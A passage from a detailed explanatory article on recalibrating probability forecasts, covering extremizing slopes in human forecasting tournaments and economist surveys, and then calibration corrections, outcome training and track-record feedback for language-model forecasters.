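| Lower self-rated expertise | Median | 2.34 | 0.184 | 0.153 |

The pattern fits both explanations. The median, which should avoid the problem at the ends of the scale, needed a smaller slope than the mean, and experts' forecasts, which should be missing less information, needed a smaller slope than non-experts'. The non-experts' mean was the worst before recalibration and the best after it, perhaps because their knowledge was more varied.

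The size of the gain is less certain. Baron and colleagues chose each slope on the same questions they used to score it. They also left out a question that seemed misleading, on which the average was on the wrong side of 50%. Extremizing does the most harm on such questions, so leaving this one out makes the method look better. A slope of 3.08 turns an average of 70% into 93%, which scores much worse when the crowd is wrong.

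This is consistent with the tournament's finding that individual volunteers were slightly overconfident, because one rule could reasonably lower the confidence of each person's forecast while another raised the confidence of the averaged forecast.

### Before or after averaging

Turner and colleagues (2014), whose work Han and Budescu review, compared correcting individual forecasts with correcting their average, using a different group of forecasters from the same tournament. They had 1,401 participants and 176 questions, all of the form "Will this happen by that date?" They fitted each map to 90% of the questions and scored it on the other 10%, rotating until every question had been in the scored group. This is a fairer test than scoring a slope on the same questions used to estimate it.

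| Method | Improvement in Brier score over a simple average |
|---|---|
| Average the probabilities, then recalibrate | 21.9% |
| Recalibrate each forecast, then average the probabilities | 19.7% |
| Recalibrate each forecast, then average the log-odds | 26.7% |
| The same, with a separate map for each person | 28.2% |

Turner and colleagues concluded that it was best to recalibrate first and then average the log-odds. The advantage must come from averaging on the log-odds scale, not from the order of the steps. When everyone shares one recalibration map, multiplying each person's log-odds by a slope before averaging gives the same answer as multiplying afterwards. This scale also seemed to work slightly better in Baron and colleagues' data, and Satopää and colleagues (2014) built a method that extremizes the average log-odds directly. A single forecast of 0% or 100% has infinite log-odds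 and would swamp everyone else's, so Turner and colleagues replaced those forecasts with 0.1% and 99.9%.

Giving each person a separate recalibration map added very little. It improved the average score by another 1.5 points but did worse than the shared map on 131 of the 176 questions. Some participants had answered only one question, so their personal maps were based mostly on data from the rest of the group.

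The constant mattered a good deal. The best shared map had a constant of about −0.7 and a slope of only 1.16, so it turned an individual's 50% into 33% and 80% into 71%. Most of the events did not happen by their deadlines, and people had overestimated their chances. A map with that constant would make forecasts worse if the next questions asked whether things would stay as they were, because the answer would then usually be "yes". Turner and colleagues also chose their test questions at random, which made their test easier than real forecasting, where every question used to fit the map has to resolve before the forecasts it corrects are made.

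### A slope from one season used in the next

An analyst can fool herself when choosing the slope, because some value will nearly always look good in hindsight. The forum post *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* makes this objection to extremizing in general. The best answer is to fix the slope before the new questions resolve, as the Good Judgment Project did.

*Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017) reports an experiment in which researchers randomly assigned more than 2,400 people either to state probabilities or to trade in a prediction market, where people buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens and the price serves as a forecast. Over 261 events and two seasons, the market was more accurate than a simple average of the stated probabilities. But forecasts from teams were more accurate than the market when the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts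 and to people with good records, and then recalibrated the result.

Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Crowd Prediction Systems*, explain how the project set these numbers for its fourth season. Before the season began, a computer chose, in order, how many old forecasts to discard, how much weight to give each forecaster, and the slope, using only the three earlier seasons, which had 346 resolved questions. The slope was 1.5 for ordinary teams and 1.32 for teams of superforecasters.

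These slopes are much smaller than the 2.43 and 3.08 that Baron and colleagues found for the first season's mean forecasts. Part of the reason is probably that less correction was needed, because team members had already shared information and the weighting had already favoured the best-informed people. Applying a slope of 3 from the earlier analysis after the weighting would probably have made the forecasts too extreme. The slope needs to be fitted again whenever an earlier step in the procedure changes.

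On the 136 questions of the fourth season, the full procedure gave the ordinary teams a Brier score of 0.203 and the superforecasters 0.156 (on the scale from 0 to 2). A simple average of the superforecasters' latest forecasts scored 15% better than the ordinary teams' full procedure, or about 0.17, so the procedure improved the superforecasters' score by roughly a tenth. Atanasov and colleagues describe the gains from the statistics as smaller than the gains from choosing better forecasters, and they do not report how much of the improvement came from the slope alone. The procedure's parameters came entirely from earlier seasons, so its improvement on new questions is stronger evidence than a gain measured in hindsight.

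### When 50% is the wrong starting point

Extremizing pushes forecasts away from 50%, but people don't always start from 50%. Suppose everyone in a crowd initially believes an event has a 70% chance, and each member then receives some private evidence. If their average forecast falls to 60%, the evidence favored "no", and a good correction would lower the forecast further. Extremizing with a slope of 1.5 would instead raise it to 65%.

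*Robust recalibration of aggregate probability forecasts using meta-beliefs* (Peker and Wilkening, 2022) proposes measuring the correction from the shared starting point instead. If that starting point is 70%, a slope of 1.5 moves a 60% forecast down to 55%.

To estimate the starting point, researchers also ask each person what the other forecasters will say on average. People with no private evidence should expect others to agree with them, while people with strong evidence should expect others to be less extreme. Suppose those who say 40% expect an average of 55%, and those who say 90% expect an average of 80%. On a straight line through these two points, a person's own forecast equals the average they expect at 70%, so 70% is the estimated starting point.

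Peker and Wilkening tried this on 910 tasks, mostly judging whether scientific statements were true, with some on state capitals, American football and the prices of artworks. They report better calibration than with several rival methods. A later version, *Robust Recalibration of Aggregate Probability Forecasts Using Metabeliefs*, points out that the method needs no past data, which would make it useful when the questions have changed and the old record no longer applies. However, quiz-like tasks are an undemanding test, because a crowd's shared starting point is probably easier to estimate for them than for an ongoing war or election.

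### Three outcomes that no longer add up

All of these corrections work on questions with two answers. When a correction has a slope but no constant, the corrected chances of "yes" and "no" always add up to 100%, but the corrected chances of three answers generally don't.

Suppose a forecaster gives three election candidates 50%, 30% and 20%. Recalibrating each forecast with a slope of 1.5 leaves the first at 50% but lowers the second to 22% and the third to 11%, for a total of 83%. If she sold bets paying $1 at those prices, someone could buy all three for 83 cents and collect $1 whoever won.

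This is an instance of the limit that Kadane and Fischhoff proved, and their argument takes only a few steps:

1. Suppose the three candidates are equally likely, at one third each. A curve that depends only on the stated number must give all three the same corrected probability.
2. The corrected probabilities must total 100%, so each must still be one third. (A slope of 1.5 gives 26%.)
3. The chance that one of the first two candidates wins is two thirds. After correction it must equal the sum of their separate chances, so it can't change either.
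4. The same reasoning works for any number of equally likely events. A 20% chance, for example, is as likely as drawing one of 200 marked tickets out of 1,000. The curve must therefore leave 20% alone, and every other percentage too.

Kadane and Fischhoff leave open the possibility that some corrections are useful, because the numbers people state may not be probabilities in the strict sense. People's answers can depend on whether they use whole numbers or decimals, whether they think in probabilities or odds, and what range they expect to need. When they do, there is no single right replacement for a stated 80%. They would rather help people give better numbers in the first place, through prompt, unambiguous feedback and clear incentives to be candid.

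One practical workaround is to rescale the corrected probabilities so that they total 100%, which turns 50%, 22% and 11% into about 60%, 26% and 13%. This raises the favourite from 50% to 60%, but the same slope would have left the favourite at 50% if the question had only asked whether the favourite or somebody else would win. The corrected forecast therefore depends on how the question divides up the other candidates.

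When the outcomes have a natural order, such as low, medium and high inflation, a tidier solution is to recalibrate the running totals. If a forecaster gives these outcomes 20%, 30% and 50%, the running totals are 20%, 50% and 100%. A slope of 1.5 changes the totals to 11%, 50% and 100%, and subtracting each total from the next gives probabilities of 11%, 39% and 50%. The new probabilities always add up to 100% because the last running total never changes.

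### European economists

Han and Budescu used running totals to recalibrate forecasts from the European Central Bank's Survey of Professional Forecasters, a counterpart of the Philadelphia survey. From 2001 to 2017, 99 experts divided 100% probability among 9 to 24 ranges for inflation, economic growth and unemployment. Han and Budescu adapted the map so that it leaves an equal share unchanged, such as one ninth for nine ranges, instead of one half.

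In one of Han and Budescu's examples, an expert put 15%, 50%, 30% and 5% on four neighbouring ranges of inflation, and the true figure fell in the third. With the best slope for this forecast, 0.62, the probabilities became 13%, 27%, 34% and 26%, and the error score fell from 0.112 to 0.062. The forecast became less certain, as it should with a slope below 1, but it also moved upwards, so that the third range became the most likely. It moved upwards because a slope below 1 lowers every running total above one ninth, and nearly all the totals were above that. If Han and Budescu had added up the ranges from the highest down, the same slope would have moved the forecast the other way, and the chance of the top two of these four ranges would have fallen from 35% to 24% instead of rising to 60%. Some of the measured improvement may therefore come from shifting the forecasts up or down rather than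 from correcting overconfidence.

Han and Budescu first chose a slope for each forecast after its outcome was known. This reduced the average error score by 52% for inflation, 36% for growth and 44% for unemployment, but no one could do this in advance, and they present it only as a proof of concept. For a realistic test, they averaged the experts' forecasts, found the best slope for that average once the outcome was known, and applied it to the next forecasts that looked equally far ahead. The table shows the mean error score before and after correction (lower is better).

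| Forecast for | Inflation | Growth | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current year | 0.090 → 0.061 | 0.186 → 0.127 | 0.071 → 0.048 |
| Next year | 0.255 → 0.252 | 0.365 → 0.406 | 0.168 → 0.175 |
| Year after next | 0.275 → 0.365 | 0.320 → 0.472 | 0.263 → 0.305 |
| Five or six years ahead | 0.320 → 0.333 | 0.364 → 0.369 | 0.527 → 0.594 |

For the current year, the correction cut the error by about a third on all three measures, and 79% of individual forecasts improved. For longer-range forecasts, it either didn't help or made them worse, by as much as 48% for growth in the year after next.

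We should expect this result because the slopes are noisy and out of date. A slope for forecasts two years ahead is two years old when it becomes available, and the forecasts it corrects take another two years to resolve. It also reflects only one outcome, so after a recession that surprised everyone, applying the best slope in full to the next forecast is much like moving Deming's funnel after every marble. Pooling several years of data and applying only part of the correction might have done better, but the realistic test did not include this.

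The fitted slopes are also a reason not to correct everyone the same way. Han and Budescu conclude that longer-term forecasts need more extremizing, because the average best slope was higher for them. But for inflation two or more years ahead, the mean slope was 1.8 and the median was 0.84, so more than half of those forecasts needed to become less extreme, while a minority needed to become much more extreme.

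### Formulas and forecasters' own corrections

Baron, Turner, Atanasov, Han and their colleagues compared corrected forecasts with uncorrected ones or with forecasts combined in other ways. None of them compared a formula with the same forecasters' own corrections, so their results don't show which method removes more bias.

Self-correction would be hard to compare directly with a recalibration formula, because a forecaster who has seen her record may already have adjusted, and the formula would then correct her forecasts a second time. Researchers could avoid this by showing a random half of the forecasters their records, applying the formula only to the other half's forecasts, and giving everyone the same new questions.

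A formula can correct a crowd's combined forecast even when the individual forecasts need no correction, which self-correction can't do. Each of the five forecasters who said 60% was right to say it, so her own calibration curve would give her no reason to change. If all five extremized their own forecasts with a slope of 1.5, each would say 65% and become overconfident. Combining their forecasts with the old slope of 5 would then give 95% for an event with an 88% chance.

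## Recalibration formulas applied to language models

Language models now forecast about as well as skilled people. The forecasting website Metaculus compared a team of ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots on questions from May to August 2026. According to Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026), the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap was 20 points in spring 2025.

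A developer can add a recalibration map to a bot to adjust the probability the model produces. This correction is easier to study in models than in people because researchers can ask a model the same question ten times and examine its record without changing how it forecasts. The formula therefore doesn't correct a bias that the model has already noticed.

### Ten forecasts pulled towards 50%

Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, described a forecasting system from AIA Labs, part of the investment firm Bridgewater. It works in three steps:

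1. Ten copies of a language model, OpenAI's o3, separately search the news, reason about the question and give a probability.
2. A supervisor model looks for disagreements among the ten and runs more searches to settle them. Its own forecast replaces the average of the ten only if it reports high confidence in the change.
3. A recalibration map with no constant multiplies the log-odds by √3, or about 1.73.

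The last step corrects for o3's forecasts clustering too close to 50%. In one case, the model estimated a chance above 99% that the 50-metre freestyle world record would survive another month, but lowered its answer to 97% to allow for unknown risks. In another, it estimated a 62% chance that an index of corporate bonds would rise, and lowered that to 60%. The record stood and the index rose. A slope of √3 turns the 97% into 99.8% and the 60% into 67%.

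Alur and colleagues suspect that this caution comes from training on human ratings of the model's answers. Changing the prompt did little to remove it, and they found that formulas corrected it more reliably.

Several formulas were tested on 498 questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions drawn from prediction markets and from data such as share prices and economic statistics. Without correction, the average of the ten forecasts had a Brier score of 0.1140.

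| Formula | Set in advance | Fitted to the same benchmark | Fitted to another benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | 0.1076 | 0.1071 | 0.1104 |
| Isotonic regression | – | 0.1097 | 0.1134 |

To fit a formula to the same benchmark, they left out one question at a time, fitted the formula to the rest and applied it to the omitted question. Platt scaling fitted this way was barely better than the slope of √3, which they had not estimated from these questions. Platt scaling lost about half of its advantage when they fitted it to a different set of forecasting questions. Isotonic regression, the more flexible method, was hardly better than no correction when fitted to that other set.

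The slope of √3 comes from a theoretical paper by Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden on combining the forecasts of several experts, not on correcting a model's caution. The average of ten model forecasts may need extremizing both because it combines forecasts and because the model is cautious. The median forecast of superforecasters who had answered the same questions also improved with extremizing, which is some evidence that combining forecasts matters, since these people had never been through a language model's training. The best slope was 1.72 for the superforecasters and 2.27 for the AIA Forecaster. Both slopes were calculated in hindsight, and Alur and colleagues kept √3 to avoid overfitting.

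The corrected system scored slightly better than the superforecasters' uncorrected median (0.1076 against 0.1110), a difference that could easily be due to chance. It also beat their median after that median was corrected with its own best slope, which is the fairer comparison.

Most of the improvement came from forecasts of 20% to 40% and 60% to 80%. A slope doesn't change a forecast of 50% and can raise one of 99% only slightly, but it can move a forecast of 70% enough to make it much better or worse. A slope of √3 turns 70% into 81%, which improves the expected Brier score only if such events happen more than about 76% of the time, the midpoint of the two forecasts. If the model had been calibrated at 70%, the correction would have worsened its expected score.

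The size of the gain is uncertain. With this slope, the change in score on a single question has a standard deviation of at most about 0.1, so the standard error over 498 independent questions is at most about 0.0045. The gain of 0.0064 is at least about 1.4 standard errors. Some of it may also come from the supervisor, because Alur and colleagues report 0.1076 as the score of both the corrected average and the whole system, and the supervisor alone had lowered the score from 0.1140 to 0.1125.

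Tests on past events can also make extremizing look more useful than it is. If a search engine returns an article written after the outcome, the model's forecast will land on the right side of 50% more often than it would have in real life, and pushing it further in that direction will seem to help. Alur and colleagues estimated that about 1.65% of search results contained such information. When they assigned a forecast of 50% to every question with at least five suspicious results, the score rose by less than 0.001, so leaks probably explain little here. Leaks could be a serious problem with other models. OpenAI's OSS-120b seemed to forecast better than the other models Alur and colleagues tested, until they found that 17% of its news queries had revealed something about the outcome.

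### The same slope on a later model

A year later, *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026), from the same laboratory, tested Platt scaling with the slope of √3 on forecasts from GPT-5.1. The paper was mainly about making a model's answers to related questions agree with each other, and Platt scaling was one of several simpler methods used for comparison. It made the forecasts worse, raising the Brier score by 1.68%, from 0.1517 to 0.1542.

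This does not show that newer models have stopped being too cautious, because several things changed at once:

| | Alur and colleagues | Yuan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | o3 | GPT-5.1 |
| Questions | 498, forecast as of July 2024 | 1,587, released May to July 2026 |
| Forecast corrected | Average of ten runs | Single run |
| Score before | 0.1140 | 0.1517 |
| Score after | 0.1076 | 0.1542 |

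The two papers also weighted the questions differently. Yuan and colleagues gave their 243 market questions the same total weight as their 1,344 dataset questions, so each market question counted more than five times as much as a dataset question.

Averaging may be the most important difference. An appendix to the later paper describes the corrected forecast as an average of several runs, but the starting score of 0.1517 is for single runs. The average of ten runs scored 0.1417. A single run contains random error, perhaps because the search turned up an unusual article, and a slope of √3 triples the variance of that error on the log-odds scale. Averaging removes much of the error before the slope magnifies it.

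Suppose the best forecast for an event is 80%, and a model's runs are equally likely to say 50%, 70% or 90%. They average 70%, so the model is too cautious. Applying the recalibration formula to the average turns 70% into 81%, close to the best forecast. Applying it to each run separately gives 50%, 81% and 98%, and the average squared distance from 80% rises from 0.037 to 0.041, so the formula that improves the averaged forecast makes the individual runs less accurate overall.

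The results of two other methods in the later paper fit this explanation. Averaging ten runs improved the score by 6.57%, and pulling each forecast slightly towards the average for a group of related questions improved it by 0.88%. If single runs were mainly too cautious, making forecasts less extreme would probably not help. The result is a little more surprising because GPT-5.1's prompt included a warning that the scoring would penalize overconfidence, which should have encouraged caution.

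Chance could also explain much of the contrast. The increase of 0.0025 in the later test is less than its standard error, which is about 0.0035 by the same rough calculation as before. The two papers' results are about one and a half standard errors apart. The later paper tests its own method against each alternative for significance, but doesn't test the scaled forecasts against the raw ones. A clean test would apply the same slope to single runs and ten-run averages from both models, on the same questions.

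Scaling also made GPT-5.1's answers contradict each other more. A slope with no constant keeps the probabilities of "yes" and "no" adding up to 100% only if they did so beforehand. Yuan and colleagues asked about each event and its opposite separately, and the total typically differed from 100% by about 22 points before scaling and about 27 after. If a model gives 70% for an event and 50% for its opposite, the slope raises the total from 120% to 131%.

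### Models that were too sure

Other researchers have found that models' raw forecasts are too extreme, which calls for a correction in the opposite direction. In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026) prompted several models for probabilities on questions from Metaculus and the prediction market Polymarket. They fitted Platt scaling to 1,917 questions that resolved between April and July 2025 and tested it on 1,614 that resolved between August 2025 and January 2026, so the formula used only earlier outcomes, as it would in real forecasting.

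They also tried the fitted formulas on 3,208 questions from Kalshi, a different prediction market. The table shows Brier scores before and after scaling.

| Model | Metaculus and Polymarket | Kalshi |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.146 → 0.129 | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.157 → 0.139 | – |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.158 → 0.142 | 0.238 → 0.251 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.185 → 0.151 | 0.258 → 0.258 |

On new questions from the same platforms, scaling improved every model by at least 10%. On Kalshi, it made Qwen3-32B worse and left Qwen3-8B's score unchanged, and the average gap between forecasts and observed frequencies grew for both models.

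The formula may reflect how often events happen on the first two platforms. After scaling, all four models were right on 82% or 83% of those questions, counting a forecast above 50% as a "yes", even though some were much better than others at telling which events were more likely. That would happen if most of the events did not occur and the scaled forecasts were nearly always below 50%. On Kalshi, the scaled forecasts were right only 60% of the time. A correction that mostly lowers probabilities will make forecasts worse on a platform where more of the events happen.

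It is less clear why these forecasts were too extreme while o3's were too cautious. Dai and colleagues used different models and questions, and the o3 forecasts were averages made after extensive searching. A model that answers without searching has less information, and its confidence may not be low enough to reflect that.

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that 11 models released in 2025 or earlier show the hard-easy effect that psychologists have found in people. The models were underconfident on easy science and reading questions and overconfident on hard logic puzzles. Across all the tests, they were 88% confident and 79% correct.

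These were quizzes with known answers. Another test, LifeEval, comes closer to forecasting. The researchers gave a model a person's sex and current age, and the model had to guess the age at death and say how likely the guess was to be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. American life tables supplied the true probabilities. For the one-year range, the models' average confidence was 34%, while their guesses had about a 10% chance of being right.

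Overconfidence depended on the type of model. Models that reason at length before answering were almost calibrated on average (54% confident, with a 54% chance of being right), but ordinary chat models were 67% confident with a 53% chance of being right. A slope of √3 would raise a chat model's typical confidence from 67% to 77%, and its overconfidence from 14 points to 24. The same slope might improve that model's confidence estimates on the easy science questions. A single slope fitted to a mixture of easy and hard questions is a compromise that depends on the proportion of each.

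### A separate constant for each source

One response is to let the formula depend on the question's source. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, built a system that searches the web step by step and keeps a running summary of the evidence along with a probability. Murphy tried ordinary Platt scaling and an extended version with a separate constant for each question source.

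One constant can't correct a model that is biased in opposite directions on different sources, which is the argument for fitting separate constants. Base rates on ForecastBench vary enough for this to happen. Murphy found that 23% of questions about whether political violence would increase resolved "yes", compared with 68% of questions about chess rankings. If a model forecast 50% for both kinds, no slope would change either forecast, and a constant that improved the forecasts for one kind would worsen those for the other.

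Each separate constant is estimated from fewer questions, so Murphy's version uses regularization, which keeps a source's constant small unless the data clearly support a large one.

The benefits were modest. Murphy measured them with the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so always saying 50% scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100. In preliminary tests with Kimi K2.5, ordinary scaling raised the index by 0.72 points when the model could see the market's forecast, and separate constants raised it by 0.98. Without the market forecast, the gains were 1.48 and 1.80 points. Most of the benefit therefore came from ordinary scaling. At an index of 70, one point corresponds to about a 7% cut in the Brier score, so separate constants cut the score by perhaps another 2%.

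With a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Murphy found no clear overall gain from either method. Murphy's main comparisons with other systems covered 400 questions. Their significance tests ignore the error in estimating the fitted corrections, so they probably favor the corrected system slightly.

The difference between the results with and without market forecasts suggests that scaling is more useful when the model does not see a market price. The price already combines many people's corrections, so a model that starts from it has less bias to remove. A formula fitted to forecasts made without the price would overcorrect once the developer added the price to the prompt.

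### Training on scored outcomes

A developer can also change the model by training it on questions with known outcomes. The model gives a probability, and the training program scores it against the outcome and adjusts the model's internal settings to make answers that score well more likely. The model doesn't adjust its answers by reviewing its record, and no formula changes them afterwards. Training on the Brier score doesn't favour exaggeration or excessive caution, because the score rewards honest probabilities.

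Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, compared this kind of training with recalibration. They asked models how likely a biological hypothesis was to be true, such as that a certain drug increases the activity of a certain gene in a cancer cell line. The models saw the results of up to 16 related experiments, but not the one that had tested the hypothesis. By design, half the hypotheses were true, so a forecaster who always said 50% would score 0.25.

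The researchers trained Qwen3, an open model, on 32,000 questions from each of three areas of biology. The table shows its results beside those of two leading models without this training. The last column shows discrimination, measured as the chance that a true hypothesis gets a higher probability than a false one.

| Model | Brier score | Part due to miscalibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
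| Qwen3, untrained | 0.334 | 0.110 | 66% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.288 | 0.083 | 74% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.277 | 0.079 | 75% |
| Qwen3, trained | 0.193 | 0.002 | 77% |
| Qwen3, trained as a classifier | 0.177 | 0.008 | 82% |

(The classifier produces its probability directly as a number instead of writing it out in words.)

The untrained models could tell likely hypotheses from unlikely ones, but they scored worse than someone who always said 50%. Igoe and colleagues call them underconfident, meaning that their forecasts were too low overall. o3's forecasts were instead too close to 50%. The untrained models therefore needed a positive constant. A slope of √3 would have lowered a forecast of 30%, already too low, to 19%.

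Platt scaling cut the Brier score by 0.077 to 0.102 for the untrained models, but by only 0.001 to 0.007 for the trained ones. These cuts are close to the miscalibration in the table, which is all that such a formula can remove. Removing all 0.110 of the untrained Qwen3's miscalibration would still leave its score at 0.224. Training lowered the score to 0.193 because it also improved the model's ability to tell true hypotheses from false ones. Claude Opus 5 would score about 0.20 with all its miscalibration removed, close to the smaller trained model.

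Igoe and colleagues say that scaling is no substitute for training because scaling needs questions with known answers, but training needs many more of them. A few hundred resolved questions may be enough to estimate the slope and constant used in scaling. Developers who rent a model from another company also often can't retrain it. For a large, steady bias like this one, scaling would recover most of the lost accuracy with very little effort.

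Telling the models to start from a 50% chance improved calibration modestly but made discrimination worse, which a recalibration formula with a positive slope can't do.

Training does not necessarily carry over to new subjects. When Igoe and colleagues trained the classifier on two areas of biology and tested it on the third, it kept between 26% and 70% of the improvement in Brier score, depending on the area. Calibration carried over but discrimination did not. They point out that half of the hypotheses were true in every area, which may be why calibration carried over, but base rates are rarely this stable for real questions.

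A model with a good average score can also react wrongly to evidence. The researchers revealed the experiments one at a time and compared each change in the model's log-odds with the change that the outcomes justified. Every model overreacted. The untrained Qwen3's changes were about eight times as large as justified, and the classifier's were more than twice as large. The trained model that writes its probability came closest, with changes about 12% too large. Random variation between answers may explain part of the apparent overreaction in models that write out a number, but not in the classifier, which gives the same answer every time. A formula applied to the final forecast can correct its average level without correcting the overreaction, so the model could still change its forecast too much when new evidence arrives.

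Dai and colleagues tested models trained on real events. One, Future-as-a-label-32B, was a version of Qwen3-32B that other researchers had trained on 5,120 questions generated from news articles. It scored 0.137 on Metaculus and Polymarket questions, compared with 0.158 for the original model and 0.142 for the original with Platt scaling. Scaling the trained model changed its score to 0.138, so the formula no longer had a bias to remove. A second trained model, OpenForecaster-8B, still had a large bias, and scaling improved its score from 0.157 to 0.141. Its training had rewarded accuracy as well as the Brier score and had used mostly open-ended questions, where the model has to come up with the answer itself.

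On Kalshi, Future-as-a-label-32B lost its advantage, scoring 0.258, which was worse than the original model's 0.238 without any correction. Its training had apparently built in some of the same assumptions that made Platt scaling fail there, and unlike a formula, those assumptions can't be switched off.

Dai and colleagues got the best results on Kalshi by training a small language model to read each question along with another model's forecast and return a corrected probability. The small model learned from outcomes and from how human forecasters had answered the same questions. It improved Qwen3-32B's score on Kalshi from 0.238 to 0.228, and Claude Sonnet 4's on the original platforms from 0.146 to 0.125, slightly better than the 0.129 from Platt scaling. Because the correction depends on the event as well as the forecast probability, it is one way around the limit that Kadane and Fischhoff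 proved, but it is harder to inspect than a slope and a constant.

### What bot makers reported

In spring 2026, Metaculus surveyed makers of forecasting bots about their methods. Bots that extremized their forecasts in code tended to score lower than the others, with a correlation of −0.30, but this was not significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. Bots with a self-critique step, in which the model reviews its own forecast before submitting it, scored no differently from the rest.

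Even if the correlation is real, it doesn't show that extremizing lowered the scores, because the makers chose their own methods. Someone whose bot was doing badly may have added a formula to improve it, while someone with a strong model may have seen no need for one. Makers who extremize may also differ in the models they use, how much they spend on searches and how many runs they average, and any of these could affect the score more than extremizing does. A correlation of −0.30 accounts for only about 9% of the variation in scores, and distinguishing it from zero would take more than 40 bots even if no other correlation had been tested.

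The survey also puts very different corrections in the same category. A slope of 1.2 on the average of ten runs and a slope of 3 on a single run both count as extremizing in code. The GPT-5.1 result suggests that even a moderate slope can worsen the forecast from a single run.

Bot makers could test their own formulas with almost no extra work by saving each probability before and after the formula changes it, then scoring both on the same questions. Both forecasts come from the same model and the same searches, so the formula is the only difference between them. Scoring them on a few hundred resolved questions would therefore reveal more about the formula's effect than comparing bots from different makers.

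## Language models shown their own record

A recalibration formula changes a forecast after the model has made it. A developer can instead show the model how its earlier forecasts turned out and let it adjust the next one, which is the closest a language model comes to informal self-correction. Asking a model for better forecasts seems to achieve little. Alur and colleagues found that changing the prompt barely reduced o3's timidity, and in the Metaculus survey, bots that critiqued their own forecasts scored no better than others. But neither method gives the model evidence about its past accuracy, as a track record would.

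### Feedback as text

A language model's weights, the numbers that determine how it answers, normally stay fixed after training, so a bad forecast doesn't change them. The model can still respond to feedback in its prompt, because its answers also depend on that text. If the prompt includes a record showing that the model was 83% confident on its last 50 answers and got 65% of them right, it may give a lower confidence on the next one.

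A short record fits in the prompt. For a longer one, developers store past forecasts in a database, and a program finds the entries that resemble the new question and adds only those to the prompt. Many systems also prompt the model to write lessons from its results, such as "don't rely on an app's popularity to predict its ranking next week", and store those.

A person can't forget her calibration curve once she has seen it, but a researcher can restore a language model's original forecasting behavior by deleting the record from its prompt. Researchers can therefore measure the record's effect by asking the model the same questions with and without it. However, nobody sets how much the model corrects its forecasts, and the correction stops if the record is left out of the prompt.

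### Guessing sketches

*Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) compared chatbots with people on several tasks, including a game like Pictionary. Players saw 25 quick sketches and guessed what each showed. The first five were practice, and players learned the right answers. They then predicted how many of the other 20 they would get right, guessed all 20 without feedback, and estimated how many they had got right. The researchers tested 164 people and ran the game 30 times with each of two chatbots.

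| Out of 20 sketches | People | ChatGPT-4 | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted beforehand | 13.1 | 13.2 | 10.0 |
| Actually right | 12.4 | 12.5 | 0.9 |
| Estimated afterwards | 12.9 | 16.1 | 14.4 |

People lowered their estimates after the sketch game, while both chatbots raised theirs. The typical size of people's error, regardless of direction, fell from 2.95 sketches to 2.36, while ChatGPT's rose from 1.47 to 3.67. People's average estimate fell by only a quarter of a sketch, though. In Bittel's university news article *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, Trent Cash illustrates the human adjustment with people who predict 18 right answers, get 15 and then estimate 16.

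ChatGPT could tell its good guesses from its bad ones almost as well as people could. A randomly chosen right guess had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 76% of the time, compared with 79% for people. Only its overall estimate was wrong. Cash and colleagues suggest that people learn from the experience of doing the task, such as how hard it felt to recognise a drawing, and that chatbots have no such experience.

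This is weak evidence about how models use a track record, because nobody told the chatbots their scores during the main game. The five practice sketches are more relevant, because Gemini saw the right answers. At its main-game success rate, it would have had about an 80% chance of getting all five wrong, yet it predicted that it would get half of the next 20 right. Cash and colleagues analysed only the main round, so we don't know how many practice sketches Gemini got wrong, but it seems to have ignored fairly clear outcome feedback.

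The researchers collected these data in May and June 2024, and both models are long out of date. The preprint, *Quantifying Uncert-AI-nty*, covers five studies and four chatbots. Its abstract describes the failure to adjust as common but especially pronounced in ChatGPT and Gemini.

### Fifty scored rounds before a quiz

Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *REHEARSE*, gave models a detailed record of their own confidence. Their method has three steps:

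1. The model plays 50 rounds of a quiz with four possible answers per question. The questions come from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The model states its confidence in each answer, from 25% (a pure guess) to 99%, and receives a score.
2. A program turns the game into a text of a few thousand words or less. For each round, it lists the model's answer, its confidence, the right answer, the score, and the running averages of confidence and accuracy. It also labels the model overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated so far.
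3. The program puts this replay in the prompt before each new question, along with a request to adjust if the confidence was too high or too low. It also adds the sentence "Let's think step by step."

The scoring rule rewards a model for reporting its confidence honestly. An answer given with 90% confidence earns 55 points if right and loses 87 if wrong. At 99%, it earns only 60 points if right and loses 187 if wrong. A model with a 70% chance of being right would average about 19 points per question if it reported 70%, 13 if it reported 90%, and −14 if it reported 99%.

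Fang and colleagues tested four models on 500 questions from each of three other benchmarks, covering academic subjects, trivia and school mathematics. They repeated everything five times, and also tested the replay and the step-by-step instruction separately. The table shows averages over all models and benchmarks.

| Added to the question | Right answers | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
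| Nothing | 63.5% | 0.311 | 0.318 |
| Replay of the game | 62.6% | 0.279 | 0.288 |
| Step-by-step instruction | 77.8% | 0.166 | 0.176 |
| Both | 77.4% | 0.130 | 0.166 |

The full method cut calibration error by 58%, but about four fifths of that improvement came from the step-by-step instruction alone, which made the models better at mathematics. Without the instruction, LLaMA-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, solved 13% of the mathematics problems and was about 96% confident. With it, the model solved 85%, so its high confidence was much closer to its accuracy. Sieck and Arkes's participants also became better calibrated by being right more often. Replaying the record reduced calibration error by only 3 to 4 points, whether or not the model also reasoned step by step.

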